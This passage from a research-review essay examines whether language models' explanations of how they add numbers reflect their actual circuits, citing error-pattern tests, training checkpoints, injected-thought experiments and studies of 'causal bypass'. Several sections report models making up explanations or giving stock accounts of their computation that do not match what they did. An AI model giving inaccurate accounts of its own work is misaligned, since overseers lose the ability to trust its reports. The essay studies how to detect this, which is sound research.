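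The calculators also differ in how often they fail. The sums 36+59 and 41+54 both make 95, but only the first needs a carry. A calculator that fails to carry will make errors only on the first. The other calculator will fail equally often on both if its estimates are equally rough for each.

To test a model's reports, a researcher could give it many such pairs and ask after each answer how it got there. Suppose the model says every time that it added by columns. If its wrong answers are nearly always ten too low, and occur only when a carry is needed, the reports pass the test. If its wrong answers are ten too high just as often, or errors are just as common when no carry is needed, the reports are probably false. The researcher should record the answer before asking, because a model that has just written 85 may redo the sum, notice the mistake and describe the second calculation.

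This test has the same structure as Siegler's, and it would also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

### What errors leave open

Different algorithms can fail on the same sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied 10,000 problems in which Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, and explained its errors without a one-digit rule. In their account, the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the carry into the hundreds in 147+255, this quantity is

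(4 + 5)/10 + (7 + 5)/100 = 1.02

which rounds down to a carry of 1. A small error in the estimate could push it below 1, and the model would then miss the carry. For 256+142 the quantity is 0.98, so a small error in the other direction would add a carry that isn't needed. These are sums on which the lookahead rule has to guess, so errors on them fit both accounts.

Other sums could separate the two accounts. In 151+250, the tens add up to 10, so the carry is certain under the lookahead rule. The continuous quantity is 1.01, which is even closer to the threshold than for 147+255, so Wen and colleagues' account predicts that the sum will be difficult. Baeumel and colleagues' set of sums with a carry from the tens probably included a few of this kind, and Mistral made no errors on that set. This slightly favours the lookahead rule for Mistral, but is only weak evidence about Qwen, which may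 work differently.

Accurate models leave researchers few errors to study. On three-digit sums without carries, the four models in *Modular Arithmetic* were right 98.5% to 100% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored at least 99% on each of Baeumel and colleagues' five sets. A model that never fails on two-digit sums could be using either of the imaginary calculators' methods, as long as it never drops a carry or makes a bad estimate.

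Researchers can choose sums that are more likely to cause errors. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) did this with 32-digit numbers and a different type of language model, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. A rule that uses only a few neighbouring columns can seem reliable on ordinary sums but fail when a carry has to pass through many consecutive columns that each add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues used six-digit sums to find errors in Llama 3 70B. The model got the thousands digit right 79% of the time when there was no carry, but 48% when a carry had to travel to it from the tens. However, a model may use one method for long sums and another for 36+59, as children do with sums of different sizes. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the probabilities of wrong answers on the original sum.

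Siegler's warning about averages also applies to errors. Mistral's scores of 77% and 71% on the difficult sets might come from a single method that uses weak information about the ones digits. But a model would also score about 75% if it worked out the carry exactly on half of these sums and guessed on the rest with a 50% chance of being right. A report of carrying would be false on every sum in the first case and true on half of them in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to sort the sums by what the model reported and compare the error rates, as Siegler did with solution times.

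## Does a model's account change when its algorithm changes?

A report that describes a computation should change when the computation changes and stay the same when it doesn't. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey gives an example of a report that fails the first requirement. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model, but only because it learned to do so in training, without inspecting its architecture.

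Models can also fail the second requirement. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four commercial models reported on their own state before and after using a tool. Their reports shifted more when the researchers described the tool in terms of relief than when they described it neutrally, even when the tool returned the same neutral message in both cases.

Researchers could test a model's account of its arithmetic by comparing checkpoints from before and after the model changes its method, or by interfering with one method at a single checkpoint and asking the same question again. They can observe checkpoints much more closely than children. Siegler and Jenkins saw each child about 30 times, and every question they asked might have affected how the child solved the next problem. Researchers can ask a checkpoint about thousands of sums, each in a new conversation, without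 changing it, and return to it years later with a better question. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys the young field that uses checkpoints to study how circuits form and replace one another.

### A new method behind the same answers

The best-understood change of algorithm happened in a tiny one-layer network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it on addition *modulo 113*, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 112 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). For example, 55+71 is 126, which wraps round to 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

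The network soon solved all the training problems but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, or *epochs*, its accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

By then the network was adding by rotation, as some language models do. It placed each number on five circles, and a step from one number to the next covered a different angle on each circle. It then scored every possible answer c to a + b roughly like this:

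score(c) = sum of cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 ) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 55+71, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. On the first circle, 21 scores 0.998, so that circle barely separates the two answers. But on the second circle, 21 scores −0.99, which rules it out. When the researchers removed any one of these five frequencies from the network's output, its predictions became much worse. When they removed everything else, its predictions improved.

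This gave Nanda and colleagues two ways to follow the circuit through training. They could keep only the five frequencies and see how well the network did, or remove the five and see how much it still got right from memory. The two measures revealed three phases:

| Epochs | Inside the network | Training problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises answers and doesn't use the five frequencies | Become correct | Mostly wrong |
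| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation circuit grows and gradually takes over | Stay correct | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Stay correct | Become correct |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network kept giving the same correct answers to the training problems while it changed how it computed them. That would be an ideal time to ask for reports, because the answers don't show the change. But this network can only output numbers from 0 to 112, so it can't describe its algorithm.

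The method could also miss a temporary algorithm that left no trace in the final network. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers also can't assume that the next network will learn the same circuit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that networks learn for modular addition, the Clock and the less familiar Pizza.

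### Methods that come and go

Some methods disappear during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a small network two labeled handwritten characters and a third to label. Early in training, the network mostly found the matching character in the prompt and copied its label. Later, it relied on the pairings of characters and labels it had learned, although it still chose only from the labels in the prompt.

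Both methods give the right answer on ordinary prompts. The researchers told them apart by swapping the two labels in the prompt, which made the methods give different answers. The methods coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and both used the network's second layer to copy a label from the prompt. A report that "I copied a label from the prompt" would therefore have been true throughout, but "I looked for the matching character" would have become false.

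A network can also switch strategies suddenly. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, gave 99 people and 99 very small networks a task with moving coloured dots. At first, only the direction of movement predicted the right response. Later the colour predicted it too, but nobody told the participants. By the researchers' measure, 49 people and 46 networks switched abruptly to using colour. Before they switched, these networks had already built up "silent knowledge" about colour, as the researchers call it, but another part of the network kept it from affecting their responses.

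Afterwards, the people filled in a questionnaire, but the networks couldn't answer questions. Of the 49 people who had switched abruptly, 39 said they had used colour. So did 18 of the other 50, some of whom may have learned to use it gradually. Löwe and colleagues asked only at the end, so their results can't reliably show whether people's reports lagged behind the switch.

Networks that learn ordinary addition may pass through different stages from those taught in school. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small networks to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned to get the highest digit of the answer right first and the ones digit last, even when they had to write the ones digit first. This doesn't show in what order a trained network calculates the digits, but it would make some of a model's accounts of its method easy to check. If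 a model gets the thousands digit right but does no better than chance on the ones digit, it can hardly have added the ones and carried.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model that does produce text on Indonesian examples that worked through problems from left to right. The model first learned to follow the written procedure and later became able to retrieve intermediate results without calculating them step by step, much as a child moves from counting to retrieval. However, the training examples always spelled out the procedure, so the model's written steps could look the same before and after the change.

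### The Small Math Model

Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, rebuilt the strategy-choice theory of children's arithmetic as a neural network. Like Siegler and Shrager's original simulation, the new model may fall back on counting on its "fingers" when it isn't confident enough of an answer. It measures how widely its confidence is spread over the possible answers by the *entropy*:

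H = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all the possible answers

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer. H is 0 when the model is certain of one answer, and 2 when it divides its probability equally among four. Unlike the original simulation, the model also has to learn to count, so its early counts are often wrong. For 3+4, its early answers include 3, 4 and 5, as well as near misses such as 6 and 8. After 50,000 training cycles, it gives almost all its probability to 7.

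Finger-counting becomes more common at first, as the model gets better at counting. It then falls to zero as recall improves, which is what the theory predicts for children. The program explicitly selects a strategy for each problem, so researchers don't have to infer it from solution times or circuits.

But the model handles only the numbers 1 to 5 and produces no verbal reports. Anyone adding a component to report the strategy would have to decide what information it receives. If it received the program's record of the strategy, its reports would be accurate by design. A language model is a more interesting test because nobody designed the connection between its arithmetic and its explanations.

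### Studies that follow reports through training

The closest existing study to such a test concerns preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products such as washing machines on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character gave hidden weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers never trained the model to report these weights, but asked for them in separate conversations. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

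| Checkpoint | Choices match the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices therefore improved before its reports did, but the reports later largely caught up. In smaller Qwen3 models, the choices became about as good as the larger model's, but the reports did not catch up during training.

The lag in the largest model may depend on where it stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the first. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers produced much better reports than training all of them. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in a layer early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

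The lag did not always occur. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. A large Gemma model also learned to report its preferences without the same delay. Reporting a lasting preference, however, is different from reporting how the model has just solved a particular problem.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, also compared checkpoints. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

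A model at such an early checkpoint may be unable to answer many kinds of question, which could explain part of the apparent long lag between having information and reporting it. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, which the model was not given. A probe could find the sentence 37% of the time even in an untrained model.

More encouraging evidence comes from models trained to explain themselves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint or some other cue. The model's behaviour changed during this training, but the explanations it was trained on still described the original model's behaviour. Where the trained model behaved differently from the original, its explanations matched its own behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task.

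Interventions that changed the model's answers also tended to change its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The explanations followed the model's new behaviour only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour. Without this constraint, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

So a model's explanations can track a change that nobody has labelled. But Guo and colleagues tested what the model would answer, not how it would work it out. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also train models to describe changes in their behaviour. If a model changes how it adds but still gets every sum right, its answers don't change.

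### Disabling one way of adding

No published study seems to have tracked both a model's arithmetic circuits and its reports of how it computed its answers across the same checkpoints. It also seems that no one has disabled one of a model's methods of adding and then asked the model how it got its answer.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, came closest to the second experiment. Ferrara altered single components of eight open models and asked the models whether anything about their computation had changed, in some cases after they had completed a task. Overall, their answers were no better than guessing. A probe could detect the alteration in two of the models with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained to report such alterations was almost always right. But failing to detect a change doesn't show that a model can't describe its method, since a person can describe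 a method correctly without noticing that it differs from the one they used before.

The experiment on addition looks feasible. It could target the digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* or the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left a model's other abilities largely intact, so the model should still be able to give an account of how it computed an answer.

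Researchers would have to disable the path only while the model produces its answer, because leaving it disabled during the explanation might disrupt the explanation directly. They would also have to trace the circuit again, because models sometimes compensate for a missing component. Such compensation could be useful, since a model that still answers 95 by another route has changed its method without changing its answer. If it answered 94 instead, it might detect the mistake and make up an explanation for it.

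As a control, researchers could disable components unrelated to the sum. A report that depends on the method should change when the method changes and stay the same in the control. If the report never changes, the model may be giving a stock explanation, or it may be unable to describe the unusual state the researchers created. Studying changes that arise through ordinary training avoids the second problem.

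### An experiment with checkpoints

Researchers could start with a model such as OLMo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from every stage of training. They could train it further on sums that its current method handles badly, much as Siegler and Jenkins gave children 2+23. The new training data should contain no explanations, because the model could learn a new description of its method from them.

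At each of several checkpoints, researchers would use the same sums to trace the circuit, record the error pattern, and ask the model a neutral question about how it got its answers. Repeating the trace would help them avoid missing a method the model uses only temporarily. They would also ask about a task whose method stays the same, to check that those reports stay the same too. Finally, they would ask simple questions on other topics to see whether the model could still hold a conversation.

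Both methods should be easy to describe in ordinary words, since a model might be unable to explain that it rotated two numbers on five circles. The experiment should also include a change away from the schoolbook method, because a model that reports carrying by default would be right by luck if it started to carry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "ungrokking", in which a network returns from calculating to memorising, so researchers may be able to reverse a change and see whether the report changes back.

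The table shows what the three main outcomes might look like, using invented figures:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the new method | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports of the new method, if they lead | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports of the new method, if they lag | 0% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Reports of the new method, if they never follow | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

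If a model's reports change before its algorithm does, the early reports can't accurately describe how it got those answers. The model may know about the new method before using it, as the 5-year-olds who approved of the min strategy did. Alternatively, the measures may have missed an early form of the circuit, so the researchers would need to check for one before calling the reports false.

If the reports lag behind the change in algorithm, something connects the two, but it might not be the computation. For example, the model could be inferring from its better answers that it must have a better method. Disabling the new method at the last checkpoint would help settle this. If the model then went back to the old method and reported it, while still giving the same answers, the report would probably depend on the computation.

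If the model's reports never change to match its new algorithm, and it can describe both methods when asked about them in general, it has probably learned an explanation that doesn't depend on how it adds. That would strongly support Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to explain sums separately from learning to do them. Researchers should still try other wordings of the question and continue training for some time, because a report that will change late looks the same at first as one that never will.

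### Why a lag is different from a fixed report

The children in Siegler and Stern's study used the shortcut for a few trials before they began to report it. In those trials, their reports were as wrong as those of someone who would never mention the shortcut. The researchers had to keep asking to discover that the children's reports would become accurate.

Studying a single checkpoint has the same limitation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the one, it might have been giving an explanation it would give whatever method it used, or it might have been describing a method it had used earlier in training. That exchange can't show which, though there is no evidence that Haiku used to add by carrying.

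If a model's reports only lag behind its algorithm, more practice at the task might be enough to correct them, as it was for the children and for Qwen3-32B's preferences. But more arithmetic would not help if the reports are fixed, and developers would have to train the explanations directly. A lag would also make reports least reliable for the methods a model had learned most recently, and a developer could easily release the model before its reports reflected those methods.

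## Do models know anything about their computation that an outsider could not guess?

A model's report can be correct without showing that the model has observed anything about itself. Suppose Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 had been that it found the last digit on one path and estimated the size of the sum on another. That would match its circuit, but a newer model could generate the same explanation because Anthropic's paper was in its training data. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same doubt about people, whose explanations of their own behaviour often resembled a stranger's guesses.

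Researchers compare a model with an outsider, usually a second model that sees the same text and has to answer the same questions about the first model's computation. If the outsider does as well, the first model may have relied on general knowledge or on clues in the text. If the first model does reliably better, it has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own processing that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

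How hard this test is depends on how good the outsider is at guessing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a strict standard that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model can easily beat an outsider that knows nothing about it, but it is much harder to beat one that has studied thousands of its answers or is nearly a copy of it.

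### What the architecture allows

When a model explains how it got "95", it can use attention to read the activity it stored while doing the sum. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the recent experiments, points out that this is the only access a model has to its earlier processing, and that this access is limited.

Depth is one limit on what a model can report about its own computation. An early layer can use only what the early layers computed at previous positions. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its answer to a sum becomes readable at about layer 19. When the model processes a later token, it therefore can't retrieve the finished sum from stored activations until about layer 20, which leaves about 12 layers to put it into words.

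The depth of the disturbance does seem to matter in practice. OLMo 3 32B named the disturbed sentence with 89.6% accuracy when Rubin and colleagues disturbed layer 0, but with 37.7% accuracy when they disturbed layer 6. More than 50 layers remained after layer 6, so a lack of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation.

Each attention component also takes a weighted average over earlier positions, which is a poor way to count them. This may be why models did badly at counting the tokens in a phrase in a 2024 test, even though they process every token separately.

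Within these limits, traces of past processing last even without training. In three networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues' probe identified the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without a disturbance it scored about 11%, which is chance. The architecture itself carries the information forward, so a model needs to learn only how to use it in a report.

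*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn about its own computation. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and its activations don't show what those people were thinking. Later stages reward answers that users prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. Knowing how it reached an answer might occasionally help a model, but none of these stages clearly rewards it for reporting how it did so. The model also has no particular reason to treat "I" in a conversation as referring to itself.

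This argument makes it unlikely that training produces introspection as a by-product, but it doesn't rule it out, because models have learned many things that nobody deliberately rewarded.

### Predicting one's own answers

In the best-known early test, Binder and colleagues (2024) asked a model to continue a list of countries and, in a separate conversation, to give the second letter of the country it would name. After training on questions like this, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour (recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). When the researchers changed how the first model behaved, its predictions changed too.

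This is evidence of privileged access, because the second model had the same records and still did worse. But the first model could succeed by working out which country it would name and taking the second letter. Similarly, a person asked "Would you say that Lincoln was the 14th president?" answers by thinking about Lincoln, not about their own mind. The test shows that a model can run its own process again, which nobody else can do quite as well, but not that it knows what the process is.

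Song and colleagues got a negative result in 2025 when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In another study, models had to estimate their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They did no better on their own text than on text by other models. This test is slightly unfair, though, because the software applies temperature after the model's forward pass.

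Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a modest advantage for self-prediction without any special training. Their four tasks all had to be done without written reasoning:

- Predict a particular word, up to the tenth, of the reply the model would give to a prompt.
- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model would take after reasoning about it.
- Work out which of five similar questions had produced a given reply.
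- Guess a secret word from ten clues that another copy of the same model had written.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The other models had no records of that behaviour to learn from, and the comparison used the average of several of them. Beating the average outsider is much easier than beating the best one, so the result falls well short of Song and colleagues' standard.

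The dilemmas produced the most striking result, with GPT-5.2. The researchers compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: the model's choices after reasoning (p), its predictions of those choices, and its immediate answers. They measured the distance between p and another set q with the *KL divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = sum of p × ln(p/q) over the two options

GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden access to decisions it hasn't yet reached by reasoning.

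A simpler possibility is that asking a model for a prediction might just make it more cautious. The average KL divergence wouldn't distinguish caution from self-knowledge, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model chooses the first option 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that gives that option 99% has a divergence of 0.78. A prediction of 50%, which contains no information about the choice, has a divergence of only 0.08.

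These tests don't include the strongest models now available, which may do better. A larger problem for the question about sums is that all these tests are about what a model will say. Naphade and colleagues distinguish this from *mechanistic introspection*, which concerns the model's activations and circuits and which they did not test.

### Noticing an injected thought

Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, come closer to testing access to internal activity. He found a pattern of activations for a concept by recording a model's activity on a prompt about it and subtracting the average for other words. He then added this pattern, v, to the model's ordinary activations, h, with strength α:

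h′ = h + αv

Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. After he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, one model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The best Claude models detected and named the concept on only about 20% of trials, but Ferrara notes that production models never falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

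The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so an outsider who reads only the prompt has no way to tell whether there was one. This makes the design much better than asking a model to explain itself and judging whether the explanation sounds right. Researchers disagree about what the model has noticed.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The results depended heavily on the layer where they injected the concept:

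| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it detected an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was usually a common, concrete and pleasant word, and 74.8% of the time it was "apple". If Qwen had partly detected the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept.

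Three more experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers put the concept word into the model's previous turn, naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if they had injected it in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, after up to about 43 words.

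Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. When a model names the injected concept correctly, it is because the injection makes the model more likely to mention that concept, whether or not it has detected anything.

Their controls show that even the detection is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it also said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, and the difference still needs explaining. But the absence of false alarms in 30 trials is weak evidence that they are rare, since a model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce none about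 4% of the time.

### Is it only a sense that something is odd?

Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." A model that can detect when someone has changed its activations should respond differently to such a prompt than to an injection.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did reasonably well when they only had to choose between an injection and nothing, but they often called the strange prompts injections too. Even when the researchers added a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Gemma 3 27B failed in the same way.

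Singh and colleagues argue that a general sensitivity to odd inputs would explain all of this. They also argue that introspection in the strong sense takes more than privileged access, because a model must have a representation of its own state as well as the state itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would often be right, but we wouldn't call that self-knowledge.

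*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* supports a more optimistic view. It kept the text fixed while varying where an injection occurred, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports the injection and where the model says it occurred. So these reports depend on something internal and aren't just a habit of saying yes. Singh and colleagues accept that models may have introspective abilities, and that training could probably teach them to tell injections from odd prompts, but argue that success at Lindsey's task doesn't show that they do have such abilities.

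When a model explains how it did arithmetic, whether it can access the content of its own state matters more than whether it represents that state in this strong sense. A model that could detect only that something had disturbed its state might notice that someone had tampered with its sum, but it couldn't say whether it had carried a one.

Some information inside a model also fails to reach its answer. When Lederman and Mahowald's models wrongly answered that there had been no injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether its computation had changed, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change. Picking the less confident of two runs would have identified the altered one about 65% of the time.

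*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an even wider gap. Researchers gave a model an internal "pain" state that changed its behaviour and could still be read where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state hardly more often than in matched controls. The only excess was 2.2 percentage points.

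### Clues in the question

In another group of experiments, models are asked to report labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. Ji-An and colleagues measured the model's activity for each sentence along some internal direction and labelled the sentence high or low. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Its success looked like introspection, since the labels came from its own hidden activity.

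Singh and colleagues found that an outsider could do the same without seeing that activity. Simple classifiers given only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model. In another version, the direction separated sentences about right actions from sentences about wrong ones, so the model could have been judging the actions. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to find the direction, the direction no longer corresponded to anything in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

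They found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs. A model that remembers that Paris is the capital of France reads a text implying that it is Rome, and then has to report how strongly it holds each belief, in one of three categories. The table compares the models with a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", and not the conflicting text:

| Belief | Model | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
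|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| Answer in the text | Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Remembered answer | Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| Answer in the text | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

Sums have the same problem. Suppose a model adds by columns when no carry is needed, estimates the size of the sum otherwise, and always reports its method correctly. Kappa would be 1. But an outsider who knew the pattern could see that 36+59 needs a carry and give the same report. Agreement between reports and circuits, even when both vary, therefore isn't enough to show that the model knows something an outsider couldn't guess. The method also has to vary in a way an outsider can't predict from the numbers being added.

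### Reports of random preferences

In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues gave models randomly chosen priorities so that nobody could use common sense to guess how much weight each one had. The models still reported these weights fairly accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses the same design for its washing-machine choices.

The models gave their reports in separate conversations, so they had no record of their choices to read. The design rules out guesses from general knowledge and from the conversation. An outsider with a record of the choices could still work out the weights, which is how researchers check the reports.

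*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains how a model could describe its own choices accurately without introspection. A model can use what it knows about Spider-Man to write dialogue in which he says he values justice, and another scene in which he turns down a villain's offer. Training might similarly give a model a stored description of the character it plays, which it could use both to make choices and to describe them.

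*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found evidence of such a common source by measuring how much each trained component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that chose equally well but reported badly. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

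A shared source helps make reports about lasting preferences accurate, but it is less clear that it would help a model report how it computed a sum. A preference can stay in the model's weights, available in any conversation, while the computation that produced "95" is a single event, and the model may have no stored description of it.

### Training models to explain their internals

If models don't report on their internals naturally, developers could train them to. Li and colleagues tried this with three tasks, using established interpretability methods to obtain the correct explanations.

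The first task was to describe features. The researchers took a feature from Llama 3.1 8B, inserted it into the explaining model as if it were a word, and asked what kind of text activates it. A language model then compared the answer with an existing description, on a scale that runs here from 0 to 100. The features in the test hadn't appeared in training:

| Explaining model | Score |
|---|---|
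| Llama 3.1 8B, the model the features came from | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help in translating the features | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without that help | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar feature in training | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 |

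Llama explained its own features better than Qwen or a larger Llama model did, which Li and colleagues see as evidence of privileged access. Llama also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached only 35%.

But Llama 3 8B, a different model, did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between 76.2 and 77.0 is within the margin of error. The advantage comes from having similar activations, which a model's closest relatives also have. In support of this, the 70B model improved by ten points after the researchers first taught it to translate between the two models' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the same general pattern, that a model trained to explain activations usually works better if it starts as a copy of the model it explains.

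The word "access" is also a little misleading here. The researchers gave every explaining model the feature it had to describe, so none of them had to find anything in its own running computation. The task tests whether a model can interpret a piece of internal activity, which is useful, but not whether it can notice that activity while doing a sum.

The second task was to predict the result of activation patching between pairs of prompts such as the ones about Paris and Rome. The explaining model had to say whether the output would change, and to what. The third used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict its answer without the hint. The figures show how often each explanation of Qwen3-8B was entirely right:

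| Explaining model | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen's advantage on hints is large, but it may have the same source as the advantage in Binder and colleagues' test. Qwen can consider what it would answer without the hint, while Llama would often choose a different answer from Qwen's. Neither task included a model closely related to Qwen, so these results can't show whether the explaining model must be the same as the model it explains or only similar to it.

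Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared models with an outsider that was harder to beat. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misdescribed a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour.

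The models got much better at this, even on prompts from new sources. But models trained on another model's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own. They may have learned how language models generally behave, which an outsider could also know.

Guo and colleagues reply that their model's explanations matched its own changed behaviour better than they matched the outdated explanations it was trained on. They think this may be stronger evidence than outperforming another model, because general knowledge learned from the training explanations would have pushed the reports towards those outdated explanations. This is a good argument that the reports depend on the model's current state, although they again concern what the model would answer.

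### Accurate reports that bypass the computation

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on what they describe. They trained small Llama and Gemma models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a certain word.

The trained models did well on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activity with a different value and asked again. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value. For neurons in early layers it often did, with correlations as high as 0.86. For late layers and words further back in the text, the reports followed the change no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that usually accompanied it.

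Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. They largely fixed it by replacing the neuron's activity during training too and rewarding the model for reporting the replaced value. Models trained this way also did better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

Developers could train a model on thousands of traced circuits until it correctly reported when it had carried a one in addition. But the model might produce those reports by checking whether the ones digits add up to more than nine, without using any information about its own calculation. Its reports would then pass every test on ordinary sums but fail as soon as its method changed.

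### Training for faithful explanations

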